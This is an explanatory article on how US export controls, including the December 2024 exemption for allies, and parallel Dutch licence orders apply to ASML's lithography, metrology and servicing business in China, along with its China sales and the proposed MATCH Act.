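# ASML and the December 2024 US chip equipment controls: the exemption for allies and the Dutch response

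## ASML's machines and the licence rules before December 2024

ASML is a Dutch company, based in Veldhoven, that makes the machines chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon. It has no competitor for its most advanced machines. The US government regards advanced chips as a military matter and has tried, with growing force since 2022, to stop China from making them. American officials cannot simply order a Dutch company to stop selling, so they have pressed the Dutch government to require export licences. They have also claimed legal authority over some Dutch machines on the grounds that they contain American parts or derive from American technology.

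On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, extended that claim to many more tools built abroad. But it largely exempted toolmakers in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. Something similar had happened on a small scale three months earlier, with two ASML models.

### What ASML sells

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask and projects the pattern in miniature onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. ASML (2025), replying to a Dutch television programme, pointed out that nobody can make a chip with an ASML machine alone and the other equipment comes from several suppliers, some of them American or Japanese.

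The smallest feature a machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens handles:

smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), a Dutch order in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, requires a licence for machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. The smallest feature size is calculated as the wavelength of the light times a factor K, which the order sets at 0.25, divided by the lens's numerical aperture. ASML's immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and keep a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives about 36 nanometres. For a dry machine with the same light and an aperture of 0.93, it gives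 about 52, so the order covers immersion machines but not dry ones. EUV machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres and print much finer patterns in a single exposure.

A factory without EUV can still make advanced chips by printing a dense layer in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. Each pass has to line up almost exactly with the one before. Regulators therefore look at a machine's "dedicated chuck overlay", the accuracy with which it aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. Most of what follows concerns two overlay values, 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres.

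ASML also sells metrology and inspection equipment, which measures the patterns on a wafer and finds defects in them. A factory uses the measurements to correct the next exposure and to catch a fault before it spoils a whole batch, and the need for them grows with the number of passes. The company's software adjusts mask designs and machine settings so that the pattern prints as intended. Lithography machines also need servicing for as long as they run, including spare parts, software updates and engineers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) notes that equipment exporters typically have staff on site to help operate the tools. A government that controls servicing therefore has some influence over the use of machines that China has already bought.

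### Two ways US law reaches a machine built in Veldhoven

The de minimis rule is based on how much of a machine's value comes from "controlled" American content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* puts the usual threshold at 25% for most destinations, including China, and at 10% for a few countries under heavier sanctions. As the bureau's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* explain, controlled content broadly means parts that would themselves need a licence, or a formal exception from one, to go to the final destination.

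If a hypothetical €50 million machine bound for China contains €10 million of controlled American parts, those parts make up 20% of its value, and under the ordinary rule the machine is not subject to US regulations. With €15 million of such parts, the share is 30% and the regulations apply. For some tools, BIS has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled part makes the machine subject to US regulations.

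The foreign direct product rule concerns how a machine was made. A tool that a Dutch firm builds without American parts can still count as a "direct product" of American technology if the firm works from American technology of a kind the rule specifies, or tests the tool on equipment derived from such technology. Each version of the rule also specifies destinations or customers, and BIS has jurisdiction only if the rule covers both the tool and its destination or customer. In the best-known case, the US used the rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, from supplying advanced chips to the Chinese company Huawei.

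In either case, the seller of an item that falls under US regulations needs a licence only if further rules about the item, the destination and the customer require one.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The restrictions on ASML began with its EUV machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let the company ship them to Chinese customers, according to Sterling's September 2024 Reuters report, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

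On 7 October 2022 BIS issued controls on advanced computing chips and the tools essential to making them, and restricted what American citizens and companies may do to help advanced chip production in China. It received 43 comments on the chipmaking parts. Many objected that no ally had adopted the same controls. They argued that American firms would lose business while Chinese factories bought foreign equipment outside US control, and that foreign toolmakers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. BIS answered that it was seeking multilateral agreement but could not wait for it before addressing the security concern.

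In March 2023 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, by letter that it would propose international controls on chipmaking equipment and take national steps in the meantime. The resulting licence requirement took effect on 1 September 2023. For lithography, it covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better, which at ASML meant the NXT:2000i and later models. These machines had previously needed no Dutch licence. The ministry expected 24 applications at the outset and 20 a year afterwards, an estimate the trade minister repeated in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (2024), a set of written answers to parliament.

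That left ASML's older immersion machines free, which did not satisfy the US government. On 17 October 2023, BIS released a rule, in force a month later, that set a zero de minimis threshold for machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Van Gerven (2023) pointed out in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that the NXT:1980Di, with an overlay of 1.6 nanometres or less, was just outside the Dutch limit but well inside the American one. He attributed the change to the foreign direct product rule, but BIS had amended section 734.4, on de minimis content.

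The zero threshold applied only to machines for factories that develop or produce advanced logic chips, roughly the 16/14-nanometre generation and beyond. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts that the NXT:1980 was now off limits "for a handful of fabs" (chip factories) and that the vast majority of ASML's Chinese customers needed no licence.

Politicians in The Hague were concerned less about the number of factories affected than about ASML now needing Washington's permission to export a machine it could export freely under Dutch law. The Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China* reported that Mustafa Amhaouch, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, called the change "hard to swallow, even from a close ally" during a debate.

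The original Dutch order, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), lets the minister withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had recently revoked part of a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, affecting a small number of customers in China. Members of parliament asked whether the Americans had requested this. The minister replied that the cabinet does not comment on individual licences or on the content of its talks with allies, so the public record does not show whether they had.

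### September 2024: licensing passes back to The Hague

The October 2023 rule included an exemption in section 734.4(a)(3), under which the zero threshold applies "unless the country from which the foreign-made item was first exported" has the machine on an export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that it does not need to add a control where another country maintains an equivalent one. A footnote lists the countries that qualify, and in an earlier BIS text it lists only Japan, which added such machines to its control list on 23 July 2023. For almost a year, then, the zero threshold applied to Dutch scanners but not to Japanese scanners with the same overlay.

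On 6 September 2024 the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, published an order that added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same band as in the US rule. It took effect the next day. According to Sterling, the Dutch text used American wording in the passages on lithography. ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that under section 734.4(a)(3) it would now apply to the Dutch government, rather than the American one, for licences for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It called this a technical change and did not revise its financial outlook. BIS added the Netherlands to its footnote, with the date 9 September 2024.

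| Machine | Before September 2023 | End of 2023 | From 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | No shipments to China | No shipments to China | No shipments to China |
| NXT:2000i and later | No Dutch licence needed | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | No Dutch licence needed | US licence for advanced logic factories | Dutch licence for any export outside the EU |

Klever justified the decision on security grounds, saying in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that technological advances had made exports of these machines riskier. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had indeed made advanced chips by multipatterning on such machines. That same week ASML's new chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese firms would be able to reach the 7, 5 and eventually 3 nanometre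 generations this way, but with so many faulty chips that production would be uneconomic. Relief from the double licensing must also have appealed to ASML, which had struggled to keep up with it, and Sterling described the decision as a practical move that should ease tension between the two governments. Bits&Chips reported that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries into tighter controls.

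The administrative effect was small. The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year after that, which would cost companies €15,000 to €25,000 a year.

The exemption matters more as a precedent, because section 734.4(a)(3) requires only that the allied government put the machine on an export control list. The ally does not have to refuse licences or judge applications by American criteria, and the Dutch government said explicitly that it would decide case by case and had imposed no ban. BIS gave up its say over individual sales under the zero threshold. In return it got a control that covers more transactions than its own had, since the Dutch requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, whatever kind of chip the buyer makes. The ordinary 25% threshold still applies to a machine with a great deal of American content, and the zero threshold applies again if a machine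 is first exported from a country that does not list it. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly the Dutch ministry has used its discretion, because it does not comment on individual licences.

The new requirement also covered servicing. In written answers of October 2024, Klever confirmed that exports of specially designed parts, software and technology for the older machines now needed licences too (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). Laurens Dassen, who had asked the questions, argued that Chinese firms could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only with American etching tools, which US companies had remained free to sell after Washington pressed the Dutch over EUV. Klever did not address this argument, beyond saying that a level playing field mattered and that each country decides for itself.

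### The 2024 negotiations

Servicing was also central to a larger argument that lasted through the summer. In June 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of US export policy, visited the Netherlands and Japan to try to expand a 2023 understanding among the three countries, according to Silicon UK's *US To Exempt Allies From Expanded China Chip Equipment Export Rules*. American officials wanted ASML, its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron and others to stop maintaining equipment in certain advanced Chinese factories, according to van Gerven (2024).

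In mid-July Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had told allies it was considering using the foreign direct product rule against companies that kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. Bloomberg's *ASML's China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024), of 17 July, named ASML as a possible target, and Quartz added Tokyo Electron. For ASML this would have been much stricter than the zero threshold of 2023, which covered one band of lithography machines and exempted any ally that put those machines on its own control list. Chip shares fell sharply, including those of American companies. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted drops of 7.8% for the toolmaker Applied Materials and more than 10% for the chip designer AMD, and argued that using the rule would undercut Washington's own effort to rally allies against China.

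Two weeks later, on 31 July, Freifeld reported for Reuters in *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China* that the administration planned to unveil an expanded rule in August but would exclude shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The rule would stop many other countries from exporting to about half a dozen of China's most sophisticated chip factories. Reuters' *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export rule* (2024) listed Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia among the places affected. Bloomberg's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) gave much the same account that day but warned that the plans could change. ASML's shares rose about 7%.

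The pressure continued despite the exemption. In early September, Fortune (2024) carried a report that US officials were still privately using the foreign direct product rule as leverage and hoped to reach an agreement with Japan by the end of the year. Japan was meanwhile weighing Chinese threats to retaliate if it agreed.

All these accounts of the threat and the exemption come from unnamed sources, and Klever again declined to discuss talks with partners when asked in parliament about American pressure. But the two news agencies agreed on the main points, and the rule BIS published on 2 December did exempt Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Six weeks later the Dutch government announced a further licence requirement of its own, in force from 1 April 2025.

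## How the Netherlands and Japan followed, and how to check the match

Reinette Klever signed the new Dutch order on 13 January 2025 and announced it two days later. It replaced the list attached to the 2023 order, mainly adding metrology and inspection equipment. Since 1 April 2025, exporters have needed a Dutch licence to send any listed item from the Netherlands to a destination outside the EU. AFP's *Dutch and US tighten controls on advanced chips tech* (2025) reports that Klever saw "more safety risks with the uncontrolled export of this equipment" and that the foreign ministry stressed how few technologies the change affected. China's commerce ministry expressed "high concern".

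Klever gave fuller reasons in the explanatory note in the Staatscourant. She argued that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to some military applications, so uncontrolled exports of the tools for making them may endanger public security. She considered the requirement proportionate, given the exceptional Dutch position in the chip supply chain. She attributed the new list to the latest technological insights and did not mention the United States. Only a handful of Dutch companies export the equipment, and it makes up a small part of their product ranges. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* named ASML and ASMI, which makes deposition equipment. Licences already granted stayed valid until they expired.

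### The two lists side by side

The December 2024 US list (Federal Register, 2024) puts the comparable tools under 3B993, one of the control numbers by which BIS classifies types of item, and their software under 3D993. The Dutch order uses its own numbers. CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* provides a full English translation of the order.

| Item | US list | Dutch list | Same scope? | ASML products concerned |
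|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection for defects of 21 nm or smaller, optical or electron-beam | 3B993.q.1 | 3B802.c.1 | Yes | HMI electron-beam tools, optical inspection |
| Overlay or focus measurement, accurate to 0.5 nm or better | 3B993.q.2.b | 3B802.c.2 | Yes | YieldStar |
| Wafer-shape measurement before exposure | 3B993.q.2.a | None | No | None apparent |
| Computational lithography software for DUV masks | 3D993.c | 3D809 | Yes | Computational lithography software |
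| Equipment that raises a scanner's output | 3B993.f.3 | 3B801.f.7 | For immersion DUV, nearly | Upgrades for immersion machines |
| Software that raises a scanner's output | 3D993.d | No separate entry | Probably, for immersion DUV | Software upgrades for immersion machines |

The Dutch text on defect inspection is close to a translation of the US text. Both lists cover tools that handle patterned wafers at least 300 millimetres across and use one of four technologies: light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better, a "cold field emission" electron source, or two or more electron sources. The 21-nanometre threshold for defect size is not especially demanding. Van Gerven (2025) pointed out in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* that the most advanced factories already deal with defects below 10 nanometres.

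ASML's *Metrology and inspection systems* describes inspection tools that scan a wafer with several electron beams at once. A tool with several beams may have only one source, so an exporter has to check each model's specifications. Tools that work differently can fall outside the entry. Van Gerven concluded that Nearfield Instruments, a Dutch maker of atomic force tools, was unaffected. The American entry for defect inspection has the same gap.

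The overlay entries concern measurements that a factory takes after it has developed or etched the pattern. To be covered, a tool must also either fit into a "track", the machine that coats wafers and develops the light-sensitive layer, or be able to change wavelength and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds. ASML's YieldStar tools take this kind of measurement, but the product name alone is not enough to tell whether a particular model meets the threshold.

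The clearest mismatch is that the Dutch list omits the American entry for stand-alone tools that measure a wafer's shape before exposure so that an immersion or EUV machine can correct for it. The omission probably matters little to ASML, whose YieldStar tools measure patterns already on the wafer. The Dutch order also has no counterpart to the American entries for plasma doping, imprint lithography or design software for multipatterning.

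The other differences are tiny. The American entry covers equipment that raises a scanner's output by more than 1%, while the Dutch entry covers increases of at least 1%. The Dutch order has no separate entry for software with that effect, but it already controls software specially designed for the "use" of immersion machines, which should cover most such upgrades.

A larger difference is that the American list also controls software and technology for developing or producing anything under 3B993. The Dutch order controls the inspection tools but has no matching entries for their software or technology. Under this order alone, a company would need a licence to export an inspection machine but not to send abroad the know-how for building one.

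### Buyers and applications

The Dutch and American rules can cover the same tool but different sales. A Dutch exporter must apply for a licence for any buyer outside the EU, and the ministry judges the risk. The American rule on foreign-made tools of this kind, a version of the foreign direct product rule, applies when the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a footnote 5 entity is involved. Footnote 5 entities are organisations marked as connected with advanced chip production on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The exporter must therefore first find out who is involved in the order.

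Suppose ASML has an overlay tool that meets the criteria on both lists, counts as a product of American technology under the foreign direct product rule and has too little American content for the ordinary 25% rule. To ship it from Veldhoven to a Chinese factory, ASML needs a Dutch licence but no American one under this rule. This is true even if the factory is a footnote 5 entity, because BIS exempts direct shipments from the Netherlands.

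ASML does need an American licence if it transfers a tool already in China to a footnote 5 entity that was not the intended user at the time of export. The Dutch licence requirement does not apply again, because the transfer is not a new export from the Netherlands. The original Dutch licence may still restrict the transfer, because the 2023 order in the Staatscourant allows the minister to attach conditions.

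Both governments use the phrase "case by case", but they mean slightly different things by it. BIS promises case-by-case review for footnote 5 entities where a foreign-made alternative does the same job and needs no licence under the rule, unless the company's Entity List entry sets another policy. The American test therefore considers whether a refusal would hand the sale to a competitor.

Klever told the Dutch lower house in October 2024 that her ministry assesses the risk of undesirable end use from the nature of the goods, the declared use and the end user. She said security is decisive, though the government also cares about a level playing field. She had not studied the precise implications of granting or refusing individual licences, and they played no part in the decisions. MLex's *Dutch export controls on chip-manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025) reported that the January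 measure would also involve case-by-case assessment.

ASML warned in December 2024 that the Dutch government might restrict immersion DUV sales to the chip factories that Washington had restricted by name that month. No Dutch order discussed here does so. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024), Klever said Dutch policy was country-neutral and applied to products, not companies.

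But the government would not need a new order to restrict sales, because all ASML's immersion machines for these factories already required a licence and the minister could refuse applications one at a time. When members of parliament asked how many licences for machine parts in China were in force and how many would expire that year, Klever declined to say. Such refusals could happen without any announcement, and the public record neither confirms them nor rules them out. ASML told AFP in January that it expected "no additional impact", but it was comparing the new order with its December statement, which already contained the warning.

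### Servicing and spare parts

The Dutch rules on servicing immersion machines are in one respect broader than the American list. The Dutch order covers specially designed parts and accessories, as well as software and technology for a machine's development, production or "use". The American entries for the older immersion machines cover software and technology for development and production, and the heading of 3B993 does not mention parts. A replacement component or maintenance manual can therefore need a Dutch licence even where the corresponding American entry does not cover it.

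Washington can also restrict servicing through its 2022 limits on American citizens and companies, which can stop an engineer from working on a machine even if nothing crosses a border. A Dutch engineer who travels to China without parts, software or technology is a harder case, and Klever did not address it in the October 2024 answers on servicing.

The parts clause belongs to the heading for production equipment, 3B801. The heading for the metrology tools added in 2025, 3B802, has no such clause, and the Dutch software and technology entries do not refer to it. On its wording, the order therefore lets the government control the sale of a new inspection tool but gives it little control over the upkeep of one already in China. For a factory that bought its tools before April 2025, this could matter more than the exact match on the 21-nanometre threshold.

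### Japan, and the move to the EU list

Japan joined the same effort as the Netherlands in January 2023. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reported that the exact terms were not public and that some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because details remained open. Without a published text, outsiders have to check each country's list against the American one.

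Japan already controlled the older immersion machines. For inspection tools shipped directly from Japan, the December 2024 exemption from the footnote 5 rule does not depend on whether Japan lists them, so the exemption is not evidence that Japan's controls match. They match only if Japan's list has the 21-nanometre and 0.5-nanometre thresholds and includes parts and software, and if its licence requirement covers all buyers. A gap in the list could send Chinese customers from ASML to Japanese inspection toolmakers.

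The main later change on the European side came on 15 November 2025, when the European Commission's new version of the EU's common list of dual-use goods took effect. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. According to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), the new version took over several items from the Dutch order, including ASML's newer immersion machines and EUV pellicles, the thin films that protect masks from dust. Dutch customs converted existing licences automatically, and the government expected no extra administrative work for companies.

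The EU list absorbed the newer immersion machines that the Dutch had controlled since 2023, but the main items that the Dutch government added in September 2024 and January 2025 stayed on the national list. These are the older immersion machines, the metrology and inspection tools, the computational lithography software and the equipment that raises scanner output. Anyone checking an ASML product now has to read both lists. For the items that remain national, they cannot tell from the Dutch order whether another EU country would require a licence for the same export.

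The Dutch government has defended national lists as a way around deadlock. A letter to the Tweede Kamer explains that international export control groups decide by consensus, which geopolitical tensions have made hard to reach. A national licence requirement at least lets the government see the exports and refuse any it suspects will be put to undesirable use.

### Alignment or a national decision

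Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* presented the January measure as in line with American limits and meant to ensure that ASML applied for licences to The Hague instead of Washington. The wording of the lists strongly supports the claim that the measure followed American limits, because two governments working separately would be very unlikely to both choose 21 nanometres, 1.65 nanometres and 25 milliseconds within six weeks.

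The second part fits September 2024, when licensing for two older machines did move to the Netherlands, better than January 2025. For inspection tools, there was much less licensing to move, because BIS had already exempted direct Dutch shipments from the footnote 5 rule, whether or not the Netherlands listed the tools. The new order mostly added a licence requirement where the American rule had left a gap. BIS had justified the exemption partly because the exempt governments had the authority to control key equipment themselves, which suggests that BIS expected them to use that authority.

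Klever described the decision as Dutch. On 18 December 2024, two weeks after the American rule and four weeks before her own, she told the Tweede Kamer that both countries had security concerns and had taken independent measures. Laurens Dassen had asked whether the government would consider the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a legal tool for responding to economic pressure from other countries, but she saw no reason to use it. She acknowledged that ASML is also bound by American rules because it has sites in the United States.

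The two readings are more compatible than they seem. The Dutch government almost certainly took its technical definitions from the American list, and after the threats of 2024, pressure very likely played a part. But the government applied the definitions to all buyers outside the EU, left out wafer-shape tools and kept the power to decide each application. Washington got a Dutch licence requirement for nearly every ASML product it had listed, but no guarantee that the Dutch minister would refuse a sale that BIS would have blocked.

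## What happened to ASML's China sales, and the US bill to press allies further

On the day BIS published the US rule, ASML (2024) said it was still assessing the effects but did not expect its long-term demand scenarios to change, because they depend on global demand for wafers, not on where the factories are. It kept its 2025 forecast of €30 billion to €35 billion in total sales, with about 20% from China.

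### Forecasts and results

ASML's forecast for total sales in 2025 was right, but its forecast for China was much too low. It expected China to account for 20% of €30–35 billion in sales, or €6–7 billion. It sold about €8 billion worth of machines to China that year, not counting servicing or upgrades.

ASML's quarterly reports give China's share of system sales, meaning sales of machines. China's share of total sales, which also include servicing and upgrades, is smaller. AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* put China at 33% of ASML's "total revenue" in 2025, but 33% is the share of system sales.

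| Year | ASML's total sales | China's share of system sales | China's share of total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | 29% | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 33% | about 28% (estimate) |
| 2026 | €43–45 billion (July forecast) | no full-year figure yet | about 20% (press reports) |

The estimate for 2025 assumes that Chinese customers spent a little over €1 billion on servicing and upgrades, as they did in 2024.

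In October 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that sales to China would "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip 'signficantly' in 2026* (2025). On the same day, ASML (2025) said it did not expect total sales in 2026 to fall below those of 2025. Its later forecasts were well above that level. In April ASML (2026) forecast €36–40 billion for the year, and in July, after a quarter with €9.3 billion in sales, ASML (2026) raised the range to €43–45 billion.

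Late in the year, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report, put China at about 20% of ASML's sales for 2026. Based on the July forecast, that would be around €9 billion, down from about €10 billion in 2024. China's share has therefore fallen by almost half in two years, while sales there have fallen by perhaps 15%. The 20% is a round number, though, and if the share were 18%, sales would have fallen by more than a fifth.

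ASML's claim that the January 2025 order made no difference is credible. Metrology and inspection tools, the main addition to the Dutch list, brought in roughly €650 million worldwide in 2024, or 3% of system sales. If China bought the same share of these tools as of ASML's other machines, it spent about €270 million on them, around 1% of ASML's total sales. These figures leave out some software and upgrades that the order also covered. Immersion lithography is far more important to ASML's China business.

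### Why the totals do not measure the rules

The fall in ASML's China sales since 2024 is not necessarily the effect of export controls. China's share of system sales rose from 27% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, The Edge Singapore reported, although neither the US nor the Dutch government had loosened its rules. The share can change that much when a few dozen expensive machines arrive in one quarter instead of the next.

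Controls can also raise sales before they reduce them. A Chinese chipmaker that expects a ban has good reason to order early, and early purchases make the following years look weak even if no government refuses a licence. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, dismissed concerns about stockpiling in October 2025, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. But ASML would find it hard to tell an early order from an ordinary one, since the customer wants the machine in either case. Machines are also delivered long after they are ordered, so part of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from orders that customers placed before the December 2024 rule.

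The older Dutch controls stopped sales of the newest immersion machines to China, and buyers switched to an older model. The AI boom raised demand everywhere else, which lowers China's share of ASML's sales even if Chinese customers buy as much as before. That growth in demand probably explains most of the fall in the share in 2026.

Measuring the controls' effect on sales would require the number and value of the licences that the Dutch ministry refused, which it keeps confidential, and of the orders that customers never placed because they expected a refusal. The sales totals do show that the controls of December 2024 and January 2025 did not cause a collapse. ASML's China business in 2025 was larger than the company had forecast when it already knew about the American rule.

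### The House Select Committee's investigation

Critics in Washington objected to the size of that business. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee of the House of Representatives, published *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the result of an eleven-month investigation. The committee obtained data for the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025 from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Together, the five companies have an estimated 80–85% of the market for chipmaking equipment. The committee took their figures as accurate. It did not look for illegal sales and accused no company of making any.

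Chinese customers paid the five firms $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of the firms' combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reported that China's share of revenue was as much as 44% for Tokyo Electron and 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials. By this measure, ASML was no more dependent on China than Applied Materials, a large American competitor.

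The firms differed in how much they sold to "restricted" companies, which the committee defined as those on the Entity List or two other US government lists, together with their known affiliates. In 2024 the three American firms sold $786 million of equipment to companies restricted at the time of sale. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the combined total for ASML and Tokyo Electron had more than tripled.

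These numbers are good evidence that American and allied firms worked under different rules, but weaker evidence that the allies undid the American controls. The gap disappears when the committee counts sales to every company on the lists by February 2025, including those listed after the sale. By that count, listed companies accounted for 19% of the 2024 revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron and 20% of the revenue of two of the American firms. Lam, for example, sold less to companies that Washington had already restricted and much more to companies that it restricted later. BIS had also approved many sales itself. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply the Chinese chipmaker SMIC or its restricted affiliates, and BIS approved 110 and denied 22.

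The committee concluded that controls on named companies do not work well enough and that the United States and its allies should restrict sales to the whole of China. The evidence supports the first conclusion fairly well, since a Chinese group can order through a company not yet on a list.

For lithography, the committee counted machines as well as money:

| Share of ASML's machines sold to China, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
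|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The 59% for 2024 is higher than the 36% of revenue because EUV machines, which China cannot buy, cost far more than the others. But the 70% for immersion machines is high however it is counted. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Buyers said the older machines were for less advanced chips, but they can also make advanced ones.

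Almost all of this happened before BIS exempted Dutch toolmakers in December 2024, so the exemption cannot have caused it. The partial figures for early 2025 show slightly lower sales to restricted companies. The committee did not know whether the decline would last.

The committee gave each company summaries of the findings about it and says it incorporated their feedback where appropriate. It also used the companies' reassurances to investors against them. Peter Wennink, when he ran ASML, had said that if China were shut out, the factories "would be built somewhere else" after perhaps a temporary hiccup. The committee took this as an admission that the toolmakers do not need China to grow. ASML's December 2024 statement rests on the same reasoning.

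The committee's complaint about fairness applies better to Tokyo Electron than to ASML. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms, which may lose orders that Tokyo Electron is free to accept. The committee acknowledged that ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so the case against ASML's sales has to rest on what China does with the machines.

### What the MATCH Act would require

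The committee recommended banning sales of older immersion machines anywhere in China, and using the foreign direct product rule to impose the ban if allies refused. Six months later, on 2 April 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill proposing similar measures, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, co-sponsored it. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April.

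Under the House bill as introduced, the Commerce and State departments would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers. They would also start negotiating with allied governments immediately. By day 150 they would have to certify to Congress that every allied country that makes such equipment had adopted matching controls, or name the countries that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

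To match, an ally would have to require licences for covered equipment going anywhere in China and refuse to grant them. The only exception is for existing factories that belong to companies from outside China and the other listed adversary countries. Covered equipment includes all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", so the distinctions at 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres would no longer matter. Unless the departments decide otherwise, it also includes everything under control number 3B993, including the inspection and overlay tools that the Dutch government added in 2025.

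The ally would also have to refuse licences for a much wider range of goods, and for servicing, at Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips, meaning logic and memory chips that meet BIS's thresholds for the most advanced production, and at any Chinese facility linked to Huawei, SMIC, several other chipmakers or a Chinese toolmaker. The bill's definition of servicing covers repairs, spare-part installation, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. It would settle the unclear case of Dutch engineers who travel to China without parts or software.

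If a country did not comply, the US government would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, or restrict the use of American components in them. The bill covers any foreign-made item with any controlled American content, and any item that contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Every modern lithography machine contains chips, so ASML could not avoid the controls by replacing its American parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted that a company that defied the rule would risk fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of American technology.

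The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same deadline but relies more on diplomacy. Its sponsors say an agreement with positive incentives is the best way to align controls. American officials would judge each country separately. Before imposing controls, they would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would harm national security.

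Both bills would reverse the approach of the 2024 exemption, which applies regardless of which exports an ally's government licenses. Under the MATCH Act, an ally would keep control of its exports only if it reached the result the US government wants.

The Netherlands lacks a policy of refusing licences to sell immersion machines to China. Both bills accept other measures with "the same practical effect", so a Dutch minister could probably comply on these machines without a formal ban by refusing every application that the bill covers, though this would leave the minister no real discretion. Time is a smaller obstacle, since the January 2025 order took effect eleven weeks after Reinette Klever signed it, about half the time the bill allows.

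### The arguments over the bill

The bill's supporters say it would close two gaps, which Senator Ricketts's office (2026) described as front companies that get around restrictions on named firms, and allies that supply tools and servicing American companies may not provide. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) argues that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines, which need constant servicing from ASML. This is the strongest practical argument for the bill, because a ban on servicing would make the machines already in China steadily less useful, which a ban on sales would not do.

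The primer overstates the contrast between American firms and allied ones when it says the allied firms "do not have the same restrictions". The restrictions do differ, but a reader could easily miss that ASML has needed a Dutch licence for these machines since 2024 at the latest.

ASML has repeatedly criticised the bill. According to 快科技, the company argues that a blockade would defeat its own purpose by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagrees. He predicted in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without the tools covered by the bill, China would probably be unable to make its own chips "for years to come".

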